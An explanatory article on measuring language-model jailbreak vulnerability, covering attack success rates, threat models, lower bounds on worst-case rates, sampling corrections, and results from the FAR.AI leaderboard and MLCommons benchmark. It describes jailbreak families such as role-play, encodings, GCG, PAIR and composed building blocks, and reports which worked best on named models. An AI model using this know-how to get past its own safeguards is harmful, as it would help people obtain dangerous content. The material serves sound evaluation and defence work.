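# Using well-known jailbreaks as a lower bound on a language model's vulnerability in a specialised domain

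## What a jailbreak test measures

A jailbreak is an input built to make a language model comply with a request that its safeguards should refuse. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with things like weapons or computer intrusion, and many add filters that screen users' inputs and the model's outputs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes such safeguards as technical interventions that prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. Evaluators test them by running jailbreaks and counting how often the model complies. They often use a fixed set of well-known jailbreaks and report the result as a lower bound, meaning that a capable attacker would do at least as well. This inference matters most in specialised fields such as medicine, biology and cyber security, where helping the wrong person could do serious damage.

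If a model declines every question on a list of plainly harmful virology questions, that does not show a regulator how it would fare against a person who tries to get round its refusals. A refused attacker will probably try again, perhaps on another model, as the nonprofit FAR.AI points out in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The AI Security Institute's testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but for some kinds of request the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40. A useful test therefore measures how often a model complies, for whom and after how much effort, and evaluators need to define each of these before they can measure it.

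### The parts of a test

Suppose a bookshop runs a chat assistant that recommends detective novels and must never reveal the culprit. An evaluator picks 50 novels and writes one request for each, asking who did it. Each request is an attacker goal, which is the harmful request before anyone applies a jailbreak to it. The evaluator first makes all 50 requests directly, and the assistant names the culprit in two replies. The baseline rate is the share of attacker goals a model complies with when asked directly, so this assistant's baseline rate is 4%.

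*SoK*, a survey of the field (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), represents a jailbreak as a transformation T that turns an attacker's goal P into a rewritten prompt T(P), which the model then answers. For the bookshop, T might turn every question into part of a role-play. A judge, either a person or a program, decides whether the response counts as a success. In this scheme, the judge compares the response with P and never sees T(P), because the rewriting can obscure what the attacker wanted.

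The judge needs a rule for deciding when the assistant has failed. This rule is harder to write than it looks, because it must cover cases such as an assistant that gives only the culprit's initials or confidently names the wrong person. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish the evaluator's success criterion from the judge used to approximate it, often imperfectly. A judge's mistakes can raise or lower the measured rate.

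The attack success rate is the share of attacker goals on which, according to the judge, an attack succeeds, under a stated rule for counting attempts. The same replies, scored by the same judge, can give very different rates under different rules. Suppose the evaluator tries three jailbreaks on the bookshop assistant, each once per novel for 50 novels, and they extract the culprit for 10, 15 and 5 novels. The average rate over all 150 attempts is 20%, while the best single jailbreak scores 30%. If at least one of the three works on 22 novels, an attacker who has all of them reaches 44%.

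Published papers calculate the rate in different ways. Chouldechova and colleagues define it as a share of goals and remark that its name is misleading because it suggests a share of attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test from the AI engineering consortium MLCommons, uses the share of all answers given under attack that violate a written safety standard. This corresponds to the 20% in the bookshop example.

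The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt on one try and answer it on the next. If a goal succeeds with probability p on a single try, the chance of at least one success in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.01 and K = 392, that chance is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues critiqued a real comparison in which one method had 392 tries per goal and the other had one. They also gave Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, 160 direct requests with no jailbreak. They made each request 50 times at a setting that makes the output very random, and the model complied at least once for 83% of the requests. An earlier study, using a different judge, had reported 31% for the same model on one try. A baseline measured on one try should therefore not be compared with an attack rate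 measured on fifty.

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can access, and what resources they have. For the bookshop, it might describe a customer who wants the endings, has only the chat window, knows nothing of the assistant's instructions and will give up after an afternoon. Chouldechova and colleagues formalise this as a success criterion, a probability distribution over attacker goals, and the conditions (resources, information, constraints) under which the attacker works. In the bookshop test, the distribution covers all the novels a customer might ask about, and the 50 chosen novels stand in for them. If the evaluator chose only famous novels, whose endings the model can probably give, the measured rate may be a poor estimate for the shop's other novels.

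The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies jailbreaks under "misuse enablement", the goal of getting around restrictions that an owner has placed on a system's use, and sorts attackers by capability and knowledge. Attackers with query access can send inputs and read outputs, while those with model control can change the parameters, which anyone can do once a developer has published them. Maple and colleagues assume an attacker with query access who sends a single prompt in a conversation with no memory. Xu and colleagues also allow attackers who revise their prompts after a refusal, and attackers who can see the model's internals. The same model could have very different attack success rates in these two set-ups, even if both were measured correctly. The worst-case rate, which is the highest success rate that any attack within the threat model could reach, is also undefined until someone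 specifies the threat model.

### Hazard, attack and risk

Maple and colleagues distinguish between hazard, attack and risk. A hazard is a source or category of harm. An attack is the mechanism someone uses to cause the harmful behaviour. Risk combines the likelihood of the harmful outcome with its severity. In the bookshop, the hazard is a spoiled ending, the attack is the role-play that gets the model to reveal it, and the risk depends on how many customers would try the role-play and how much a spoiled ending harms them.

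In principle, an evaluator can combine any attack with any hazard and arrange the combinations in a grid. Maple and colleagues did this with 264 requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards. They gave the requests to eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), first directly and then inside known jailbreaks. They call the change in the rate of safe responses between the two the Resilience Gap.

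| Hazard | Violating responses, direct requests | Violating responses, under attack | Resilience Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All eleven hazards | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The pooled figure leaves out most of what an evaluator in one field would want to know. Direct weapons requests rarely produce unsafe responses, but under attack their rate of unsafe responses is close to the average for all hazards. Rates for the eleven hazards span almost 19 points on direct requests and less than 8 under attack, so a low rate on direct requests in a field is weak evidence that the field is well defended.

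The small numbers call for some caution, though, because 24 requests to eight models make 192 responses, and 1.56% of those is only three. Maple and colleagues also favoured requests that most models in a screening round had handled safely and at least two had not, so the sample is not random. The jump for violent crimes, from three responses in 192 to one in six, is too large to be explained by sampling luck, although a judge that errs more often on attacked responses could account for part of it. The ranking of hazards with similar rates is much less certain.

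None of these figures measures risk. They include no estimate of how many people would try a jailbreak, and a defamatory paragraph counts as much toward the total as a set of weapons instructions.

### Three degrees of adaptation

Jailbreaks also differ in what happens after the model refuses. In a fixed attack, the evaluator sends a prompt prepared beforehand, records the answer and does nothing more. In the bookshop, this would be a list of 50 disguised questions that the evaluator wrote last week. An off-the-shelf search attack is a published algorithm that queries the model and revises its prompt in response to the answer. The evaluator runs it without redesigning it for the defence at hand. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against this particular model and its defences. If the bookshop has a filter that blocks any reply containing a character's name, the adaptive attacker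 finds out about the filter and plans around it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) draws much the same distinctions in criticising the usual tests of defences, which rely on static prompts or on weak searches not designed for the defence.

A static attack can be elaborate. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's technical report, count a prompt as static even if a language model has rewritten it, provided that the rewriting model never sees the target's response. They also count scripted follow-up messages as static, because the text is the same whatever the target replies. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), a study of how robust automated judges are, similarly distinguishes a conversation that the attacker writes in advance from one in which the attacker reads each answer before writing the next turn. It treats an attacker who knows the system's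 instructions or filtering rules as a separate, stronger case.

The distinction between fixed and adaptive attacks is slightly less clear when a test tries many attacks. Timm and colleagues assembled 1,500 combinations of mostly public techniques and screened them in three rounds, each time dropping those that had failed too often. Each combination stayed the same throughout, so each is a fixed attack, but the screening used the target's answers to find out which ones worked, much as a patient attacker with a long list would.

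A canonical attack is a jailbreak method that is published, widely studied and usable against many models. Some canonical attacks are fixed prompts that circulate on the internet, but many are not. Of the 34 published methods that Xu and colleagues catalogue, roughly seven in ten need iterative feedback from the target model. Two of the best known, both from 2023, are in that group. GCG uses the model's internal gradients to search for a string of text to append to the request, and PAIR has one language model repeatedly rewrite a prompt based on another model's answers. Persona templates and ciphers mostly need no feedback. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how the discovery of jailbreaks has moved from manual work towards automated search, so the number of canonical attacks that use search probably grows each year.

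A search method becomes a fixed attack when an evaluator runs the search against a stand-in model, saves the resulting prompt, and sends it to the model under test. Chouldechova and colleagues call this a transfer attack, and they call it a direct attack when the search runs on the target itself. Some of the attacks that Maple and colleagues used were built with this kind of search, but the models under test received only finished prompts. A model used to build the attacks would have been at a disadvantage, so the rules barred such models from the test. One of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, was included by mistake, and the team noticed only after collecting the responses. An evaluator who reports having "run the canonical attacks" has therefore left out the important detail of whether any search ran on the model that received the score.

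### Vulnerability in one field

Domain-specific vulnerability here means the rate at which a model complies with harmful requests in one field. Timm and colleagues, for instance, wrote 360 attacker goals, 72 for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They scored each domain separately and called a jailbreak universal when the same attack succeeded on more than 75% of the goals in at least one domain. A universal jailbreak may therefore still fail in other domains.

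A model's compliance with a jailbreak does not prove that its answer is harmful. The human labellers who checked the scoring for Timm and colleagues required a successful response to contain specific, actionable content, detailed enough that an expert could assess its accuracy, but nobody had to make that assessment. The labellers were experienced in testing models but had no specialist training in the subjects, and the automated scoring used checklists drawn from another language model's answers. A reply could therefore pass while being detailed, on topic and wrong, just as a bookshop assistant that names the wrong murderer breaks its rule against spoilers without revealing the ending.

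Measuring harm takes another kind of study, such as the human uplift evaluations that the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) lists as a separate part of its work. These assess how bad actors might use a system to carry out real harmful tasks, compared with what they could do with existing tools such as internet search. A model that rarely complies could give an attacker more uplift than one that often does, if its few harmful answers contain information the attacker could not find elsewhere and the other model's answers are easy to find with a search.

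## Why a fixed set of attacks gives a lower bound

No evaluator can measure the worst-case rate directly, because a threat model usually permits far more attacks than anyone could try. A customer with a chat window, for example, may send any message that fits in it. But the evaluator can try some of these attacks, and an attacker who sent the same messages could expect the same success rate, so evaluators treat the measured rate as a lower bound on the worst case.

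### The derivation

Let p(a, g) be the probability that attack a succeeds on attacker goal g. The attack's true success rate, R(a), is the average of p(a, g) over all goals in the domain. In the bookshop, R(a) is the chance that jailbreak a gets the model to name the culprit of a novel picked at random from those customers might ask about. The worst-case rate W is the largest R(a) among all attacks the threat model allows.

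If t is a tested attack that the threat model permits, then R(t) ≤ W, because W is the largest value of R over all permitted attacks. Each such attack therefore gives a lower bound on W, and the one with the largest R(t) gives the highest bound. Testing another attack can raise this bound but never lower it.

The proof is short because it assumes little. The attack can be crude or sophisticated, and it can be a fixed prompt or a search. But we can't tell from the inequality how far W lies above R(t). If the best tested attack has a true rate of 20%, W could be 21% or 100%.

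The argument comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines adversarial risk as the worst loss (a score for how wrong the classifier is) that any small alteration of an image can cause, averaged over images. Researchers generally cannot compute this worst loss, so they substitute the loss that a particular attack causes. An attack can miss the most damaging alteration, so the loss it causes may be lower than the worst loss but never higher. Unlike an ordinary test score, which is right on average, this substitute is therefore biased downwards, and any attack gives a valid lower bound on the true risk.

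Uesato and colleagues called the difference between the true risk and the measured risk "obscurity". A model may look robust because it has few weak points or because the attack is bad at finding them, and the measured figure alone is not enough to tell which. One image defence had 75% accuracy under attack in its original evaluation, but 0% under Uesato and colleagues' stronger attack. Papers on image classifiers usually report accuracy rather than risk, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy.

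### Conditions for the bound

The inequality compares two rates for the same system, threat model, success criterion and set of goals, so a real test has to match the claim on all four.

The system includes its filters, hidden instructions and settings. Chouldechova and colleagues include the hidden instructions and the randomness setting in their definition of the target system. If the evaluator tests the bare model behind the bookshop's assistant and gets 20%, that figure is not a lower bound for the assistant customers use, because the assistant has a filter that blocks characters' names.

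The threat model has to permit the attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing image defences, gives the example of a defence whose designers claim that it withstands alterations up to a certain size. Fooling it with a larger alteration is useful research, but does not refute the claim. The guide also points out that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to refute.

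The same issue came up with language models in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which tested about 30 jailbreaks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. Its threat model gave the attacker a chat interface but no way to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. One of the attacks replaced the system prompt and succeeded on 53% of the harmful requests put to GPT-4. The paper included this attack for comparison and noted that it fell outside the threat model. The 53% is therefore a lower bound on the success rate available to someone building a product on GPT-4, who can write the system prompt, but not to an ordinary user.

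Success also has to mean the same thing in the test as in the claim. If the evaluator counts a reply that gives the culprit's initials as a success, but the shop objects only to full names, the measured rate can exceed the shop's worst case. Errors by the judge can also cause this.

Finally, the goals have to be a sample from the domain, which a list of famous novels is not.

A lower bound measured under one threat model also holds under any other that permits the same attacks and more, because adding attacks to a set cannot lower the worst-case rate. For example, a bound measured with single prompts sent through a chat window also applies to an attacker who can have long conversations with the same system, or who has a copy of the model's parameters. It does not carry over to a weaker attacker. Carlini and colleagues apply the same logic to defences. A defence that withstands an attacker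 with complete knowledge of the model will also withstand an attacker with none, but the reverse does not follow.

### Averages, best attacks and unions

An evaluator who has tested several attacks can summarise the results in different ways, which bound different things. These four quantities run from lowest to highest:

1. the mean of R(t) over the tested attacks
2. the highest R(t) of any single tested attack
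3. the average over goals of the highest p(t, g) among the tested attacks
4. the average over goals of the highest p(a, g) among all permitted attacks

The order holds for three reasons. A mean cannot exceed the largest number in it. Choosing the best attack for each goal does at least as well on every goal as using one attack throughout. If the threat model permits all the tested attacks, the best permitted attack for a goal is at least as good as the best tested one.

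The last quantity is the worst case for an attacker who may pick a different attack for each goal. It can be higher than W, the worst case for an attacker who uses one attack throughout. Suppose the threat model permits only two disguises. One always works on novels set in England and never on others, and the other does the reverse. If half the novels are set in England, each disguise succeeds on 50% of the catalogue, but an attacker who picks the right one each time succeeds on 100%. The per-goal average is therefore not a lower bound on the success rate of someone who wants a single jailbreak to sell to other people.

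Most evaluators do not know p(t, g). They have one reply for each pair of attack and goal, and they count a goal as broken if any of the k attacks succeeded. This describes an attacker who tries each attack once. Suppose three attacks each have a 10% chance of succeeding on some goal. Using only the best of them gives a 10% chance of success, but trying all three gives 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, if the attempts are independent. The two success rates are equal if the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt.

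An evaluator who wants the per-goal average has to repeat each attack to estimate the probabilities. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) did something similar for image classifiers with a random component. For each image, they took the attack that did best on average over five runs.

Suppose the evaluator extends the bookshop test to 100 novels and tries each of three jailbreaks once on every novel. The jailbreaks extract 12, 20 and 9 culprits, and at least one jailbreak succeeds on 31 of the novels. This example ignores sampling error for now.

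| Statistic | Value | What it bounds from below |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over the three attacks (41 of 300) | 13.7% | Worst case for one attack used once per novel, but loosely |
| Best single attack (20 of 100) | 20% | Worst case for one attack used once per novel |
| At least one of three (31 of 100) | 31% | Worst case for an attacker with three attempts per novel |

The mean is the expected success rate of someone who picks one of the three jailbreaks at random. It is a valid lower bound but weaker than necessary, and the evaluator could bring it as close to zero as they liked by adding jailbreaks that never work. An attacker limited to one attempt would achieve the 31% only if the assistant's replies never varied and the attacker could tell in advance which jailbreak suits which novel.

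The differences can be much larger in practice. Wei and colleagues tested jailbreaks on 32 harmful requests and also counted the requests on which at least one of 28 attacks succeeded. On Claude v1.3, the 28 attacks succeeded on about 17% of requests on average, the best one on 84%, and at least one of them on every request. For GPT-4, the figures were about 32%, 94% and 100%. They called the last figure an "adaptive attack", meaning an attacker who picks the jailbreak to suit the request, although it is a count over a fixed list. They had also set the models to minimise randomness, so an attacker who knew which jailbreak to use would have come close to the same result with one attempt per request, but one who did not know might have needed 28.

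Different settings of one method can also act as different attacks. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tests the prompt-rewriting method PAIR with three templates for the rewriting model's instructions. On the small open model Mistral-7B, the best template succeeded on 69% of goals, and counting a success with any of the three templates raised this to 88%. On the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the figures were 75% and 93%. An evaluator who ran PAIR with only one template would have a correct lower bound, but one well below what PAIR can do.

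Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the most successful attack on each image and then averaging over images, though they note that the best single attack often comes very close to this figure. Croce and Hein found the same when they ran four attacks on 49 image classifiers. They counted an image as broken if any of the four succeeded, and this combined count exceeded that of the best single attack by at most about 2 percentage points. The gap was 16 points for Claude v1.3, and 18 or 19 for the PAIR templates. Extra attempts account for some of the PAIR gap, since PAIR's searches are partly random. Even so, different jailbreaks seem to succeed on different goals much more often than different image attacks fool a classifier on different images, so the choice of statistic matters more for language models.

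### Sampling error and the choice of the best attack

All these rates come from a limited sample of goals. With another 100 novels, the jailbreak that extracted 20 culprits might extract 15 or 26. The best estimate of its success rate is 20%, but if the evaluator chose it before seeing any results, a standard binomial calculation gives a one-sided 95% lower limit of about 14%. If the true rate were below that, 20 or more successes in 100 would happen less than one time in twenty. The calculation treats the goals as independent random draws, so the limit should be lower if the list contains many near-duplicates.

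The 14% is also too high if the evaluator tried several jailbreaks and reported only the highest score. Part of that jailbreak's lead over the others is usually luck. Suppose 20 jailbreaks all have a true success rate of 10%, and the evaluator tries each on 100 goals. If their results are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 16% on average. Reporting 16% as a lower bound would be a mistake, because no tested attack is that good. The worst-case rate could still be above 16%, but the test would not be evidence of that. The bias grows with the number of attacks and shrinks with the number of goals.

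The simplest fix is to choose the attack using one set of goals and score it on another. Wei and colleagues took the three attacks that worked best on the 32 requests and ran them on 317 new ones, which they did not look at until they had collected the data. GPT-4's best attack scored 94% on the first set and 93% on the second, and Claude's scored 84% and then 89%. Luck in the first round seems to have mattered little, perhaps because the winning attacks were far ahead of most of the others. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the new requests came from a different source. GPT-4 wrote them, and the researchers kept only those that both models refused when asked directly.

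Testing a chosen attack on fresh replies to the same requests is a weaker safeguard than testing it on fresh requests. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, compared nine fixed attacks on 100 harmful requests. They used one batch of model outputs to choose an attack for each request and a separate batch to score it. This removes the luck that comes from randomness in the model's outputs but, as Zhou and Wang note, does not test whether the chosen attack would work on other requests.

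An evaluator with no goals to spare can correct for the number of attacks instead. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest method, divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of attacks. With three attacks, the lower limit for 20 successes in 100 drops from about 14% to about 12%. With 1,500 attacks, the number FAR.AI's team screened, it would drop to about 7%.

Splitting the goals also loosens the lower limit, because each half is smaller. If the evaluator picks the best jailbreak on 50 novels and that jailbreak then extracts the culprit in 10 of the other 50, the lower limit is about 11%, however many jailbreaks were in the first round. So the correction is slightly better with three jailbreaks, but splitting is clearly better with hundreds.

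The number of goals for which at least one attack succeeded needs no such correction if the evaluator chose the attacks beforehand, because no one selects the best attack after seeing the results. At least one attack succeeded for 31 of the 100 novels, which gives a lower limit of about 23% on the success rate of an attacker with three attempts per novel.

Observing zero successes does not imply zero underlying risk, as Zhou and Wang remark of their own samples. If a jailbreak chosen in advance fails on all 100 goals, its true success rate is probably below about 3%, because an attack with a 3% rate would fail 100 times in a row only about 5% of the time. This limit applies only to that jailbreak, not to others that the evaluator did not try. As a lower bound on the worst-case rate, zero is uninformative because it is true of every system.

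### Bounds from the other side

Ruling out untested attacks requires a proof that covers all of them. Researchers working on image classifiers call this certification, which means proving that no alteration within a stated distance of an image can change the classifier's answer. A certificate gives an upper bound on how bad the worst case is, whereas an attack gives a lower bound.

A lower bound and an upper bound together can confine the true value to a narrow range. Croce and Hein tested a classifier of handwritten digits that was proven to keep at least 93.32% accuracy however an attacker altered the images within a set limit. Their four attacks together reduced its accuracy to 93.96%. The true worst-case error rate on those images is therefore between 6.04% and 6.68%.

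Certificates are hard to get, even for images. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that certificates often required a network designed with the proof in mind, and that verifying even modestly sized networks was often computationally intractable. The proofs also cover only a specific set of images.

With jailbreaks, it is also hard to say which inputs the proof should cover. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an upper bound on a model's vulnerability to attacks that stay within a small neighbourhood of the original input. The bound does not apply to jailbreaks because they leave that neighbourhood. For example, a role-play that ends by asking for the murderer's name may share hardly a word with the direct question. For these attacks, the paper proposes a model fitted to data, which gives an estimate rather than a guarantee. The best jailbreak in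 the bookshop test scored 20%. Without an upper bound, that result is compatible with a worst-case rate anywhere from about 12% (the lower limit after correcting for three attacks) to 100%.

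## How representative attacks are chosen

So far the bookshop's evaluator has used three jailbreaks without explaining why they were chosen. The choice cannot make the lower bound false, but it affects how close the bound comes to the worst-case rate and what else a reader can learn from the result. Evaluators usually justify their choice by calling the attacks representative, but they do not all mean the same thing by that word.

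### Coverage, realism and strength

A set of jailbreaks can be representative in coverage, realism or strength. Coverage means the set includes every known way of getting a model to drop a refusal, such as role-play or encoding the request. Realism means the set resembles what attackers really send. Strength means the best attack in the set does nearly as well as the best attack anyone could make, so the lower bound is tight.

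A set can have one of these properties and lack the other two. Suppose the bookshop's evaluator knows of eight mechanisms, draws up three lists of jailbreaks and gets these results:

| List | Mechanisms covered | Do customers use these attacks? | Best attack's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One published jailbreak for each mechanism | 8 of 8 | Rarely | 12% |
| Forty messages copied from the shop's chat logs | 2 of 8 | Yes | 6% |
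| One odd prompt from a long automated search | 1 of 8 | No | 85% |

If the shop only wants the highest lower bound, the odd prompt is the best choice, although a threat model that gives the customer one afternoon might exclude it unless somebody has posted it online. The chat logs are better for estimating how often the shop's current customers succeed. The list of eight is useful to whoever has to fix the assistant, because it shows which kinds of disguise the assistant handles badly.

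A set with one attack of each kind is more likely to include a strong one than a set with eight versions of the same trick, because an evaluator does not know beforehand which mechanism a model is weak against.

Coverage depends on how the evaluator classifies attack mechanisms. Xu and colleagues sorted 34 published methods into seven types and chose 13 for their experiments to cover all seven. Three types account for 23 of the 34 methods: attacks guided by a model's internal signals, attacks built on human persuasion or framing strategies, and attacks written by another language model. One type contains only one method. A set with equal numbers from each type would therefore differ considerably from a random sample of the literature.

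Maple and colleagues' MLCommons scheme has four families, eight categories and seventeen narrower mechanisms, and classifies an attack by how it gets past the safeguards when the model reads it. Xu and colleagues put PAIR among the attacks that a language model writes, because of how it produces its prompts. Under the MLCommons scheme, a finished PAIR prompt might count as role-play or as something else, depending on what it contains. Because the same attack can be classified differently under the two schemes, a claim to cover all known mechanisms means little unless the evaluator names the scheme.

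There is little evidence about how realistic the chosen attacks are. Timm and colleagues took ideas from published papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the MLCommons test, used public attacks that it described as "widely shared and known". Attackers could therefore find these attacks, but neither team measured how often anyone uses them. The MLCommons scheme gives a prevalence for each mechanism, but this is the mechanism's share of the evidence that MLCommons used to build the scheme, not of real attempts. Data on real attempts would probably have to come from the companies that run the models.

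### Attacks assembled from parts

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, published in July 2026, is a useful test of how far coverage and strength can come apart, because it used two sets of attacks with similar coverage and very different strength. Timm and colleagues broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks:

- 23 core strategies, which carry the harmful request and can work alone, such as a fictional frame or a document for the model to complete
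- 21 augmentations, such as a persona or an appeal to authority, which support the attack without carrying the request
- 17 transformations, which encode or translate the text, or turn it into another medium such as an image
- 6 follow-ups, which are scripted messages sent after the model's first reply.

A variant consists of one core strategy, any number of augmentations, at most one transformation and at most one follow-up. If all the blocks were compatible, there would be 23 × 2²¹ × 18 × 7 variants, or about 6 billion. (The 18 transformation options and 7 follow-up options each include using none.) Timm and colleagues excluded invalid combinations and still counted more than 100 million.

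They could test only a tiny fraction of these, so they made two pools. For the random pool of 1,000 variants, they spread the variants evenly over the 23 core strategies and picked everything else at random. For the expert pool of 500, one experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) chose what to add to each core strategy, regularly including blocks that had worked well before and leaving out those that seemed likely to fail. This pool was also spread evenly over the core strategies, to stop the red-teamer from refining a single favourite.

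The targets were the flagship models of four companies: Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google DeepMind, Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI. Timm and colleagues accessed them through the companies' own interfaces, so the results reflect any filters the companies run there. Half of the 360 attacker goals were technically specific requests that outside experts had reviewed, and half were plainer requests with an obvious harmful purpose.

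Timm and colleagues made each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak, and the models almost always refused. Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of the requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none. Any high success rate in the main test must therefore come from the jailbreaks.

Running 1,500 variants on 360 goals against four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts. Timm and colleagues instead used a filter with three stages, which they applied separately to each combination of variant, model and domain:

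1. They tried the variant on 8 goals in the domain and kept it if it succeeded on at least 4.
2. They tried it on 24 other goals and kept it if it succeeded on at least 12.
3. They tried it on all 72 goals in the domain, where the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak means 54 successes.

The first stage took 240,000 attempts, about a ninth of the full number, and probably discarded few good attacks. By a binomial calculation, a variant that works on 75% of a domain's goals has about a 97% chance of surviving both screening stages. A variant that works on 10% of goals would pass the first stage only about once in 200 times. These figures ignore the judge's mistakes, most of which were real successes it missed. The last stage reuses the 32 goals from the screening, so it is not a completely fresh test, unlike the one Wei and colleagues ran on their best three attacks.

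### Random and expert combinations

The two pools gave very different results on the two weaker models. This table counts the variants that were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain:

| Model | Random pool (1,000) | Share of pool | Expert pool (500) | Share of pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 6.3% | 385 | 77.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 1.8% | 231 | 46.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
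| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Timm and colleagues remark that expert guidance produced roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The expert pool was half the size of the random pool, so the difference in rates is larger. A variant from the expert pool was about 12 times as likely to be universal against Grok 4.5 as one from the random pool, and about 26 times as likely against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

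How variants are chosen matters a great deal in smaller tests. If an evaluator tested only twelve variants from the random pool, the chance of including at least one universal jailbreak would be about 54% for Grok 4.5 and 20% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The evaluator would probably find none for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although nearly half of the expert's variants were universal against it. Twelve variants from the expert pool would almost certainly include one for either model.

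If a single attack works on 75% of the goals in a domain, the worst-case rate for that domain is at least about 75%, setting aside sampling error. Finding 384 more attacks that clear the same threshold does not raise this lower bound. The number of these universal jailbreaks is evidence of how easily an attacker would find one, which FAR.AI also expresses as an estimated cost in dollars.

Timm and colleagues used the random pool to estimate what each building block contributes, by comparing the success rate of variants that contained a block with the rate of those that did not. The five blocks that the expert used far more often than chance all raised the success rate. Five that the expert avoided made almost no difference or lowered it. The expert's instincts were therefore good, and adding another trick to a jailbreak can make it less effective.

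Timm and colleagues also asked whether the expert had found new weaknesses or only exploited the same ones more effectively. They paired Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with each of the five domains and ranked the ten pairs by average success rate, once for the random pool and once for the expert pool. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.93, where 1 would mean the same order. They concluded that the expert's attacks were more effective but exploited the same weaknesses.

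The correlation fits that conclusion, but the design made a high value likely because both pools draw on the same 67 blocks and 23 core strategies. Neither pool could expose a weakness that none of these blocks targets. The correlation also rests on only ten pairs from two models. The result suggests that, within one toolkit, a random sample is good enough to show where a model is weakest, though it is a poor guide to how weak the model is there.

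The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are harder to interpret. If 1,000 random draws contain no universal jailbreak, their share among all the variants is probably below 0.3%. But there are 10⁸ variants, so the toolkit could still produce up to about 300,000 jailbreaks that work on these models. The expert pool's zero is stronger evidence against this, because the expert's variants did so well on other models. The models' reasoning settings do not explain the zeros, since Timm and colleagues screened these two at medium reasoning and the others at high, and they expect more reasoning to make a model harder to jailbreak.

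FAR.AI deliberately excluded attacks that change in response to a refusal, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with FAR.AI's Adam Gleave. Gleave treats the test as a minimum standard that any deployed model should meet. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies repeats the institute's finding that every system it had tested was vulnerable. Those systems were older than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the finding does not prove that these two are vulnerable. Still, it is a good reason to treat zero successes from a fixed set of attacks as a loose lower bound on vulnerability, not as a sign that the worst-case rate is low.

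### One attack for each mechanism

For the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, published in October 2026, Maple and colleagues prioritised coverage by picking twelve existing attacks, with at least one from each of their eight categories. They assign each attack to only one of seventeen narrower mechanisms, so at least five mechanisms have no attack. They dropped one attack from the analysis because the judge could not assess it properly. It was the only attack in the content framing and deception category, so the published results cover eleven attacks and seven categories.

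The researchers made some effort to choose strong versions of each attack. They tested the settings from the original publications on three development models, using about 15 practice requests, and kept the settings with the highest success rates. Even so, they could not always reproduce the published rates. They suggest this is because some earlier studies counted any reply that was not a refusal as a success, older models were easier to jailbreak, and attacks optimised for one model often do badly on others.

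In the pooled figures given earlier, the rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on the seed prompts (the original requests, before any jailbreak) to 18.65% under attack. Goel and colleagues introduced the Resilience Gap in the first version to measure this kind of drop in safety, using the same hazards, judge and grading with and without jailbreaks.

The 18.65% is an average over attacks, so, as with the bookshop's three jailbreaks, it is a looser lower bound than the best attack would give. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encoding tricks, direct instructions to ignore the rules, and two categories of small changes to the text all had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%. An attacker free to choose would use the more effective attacks more often. Including every mechanism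 loosens the bound further, because some mechanisms no longer work well.

Even the 35.7% is probably lower than the rate of the best attack. It may average over several attacks in the category, and it averages over all eight systems, so it is not a lower bound for any one of them. Outsiders cannot work out the best attack for each system, because MLCommons withholds the results for individual attacks and does not break down each system's results by category. MLCommons says it withholds these details because they could help attackers and because it cannot yet attach proper margins of error to them.

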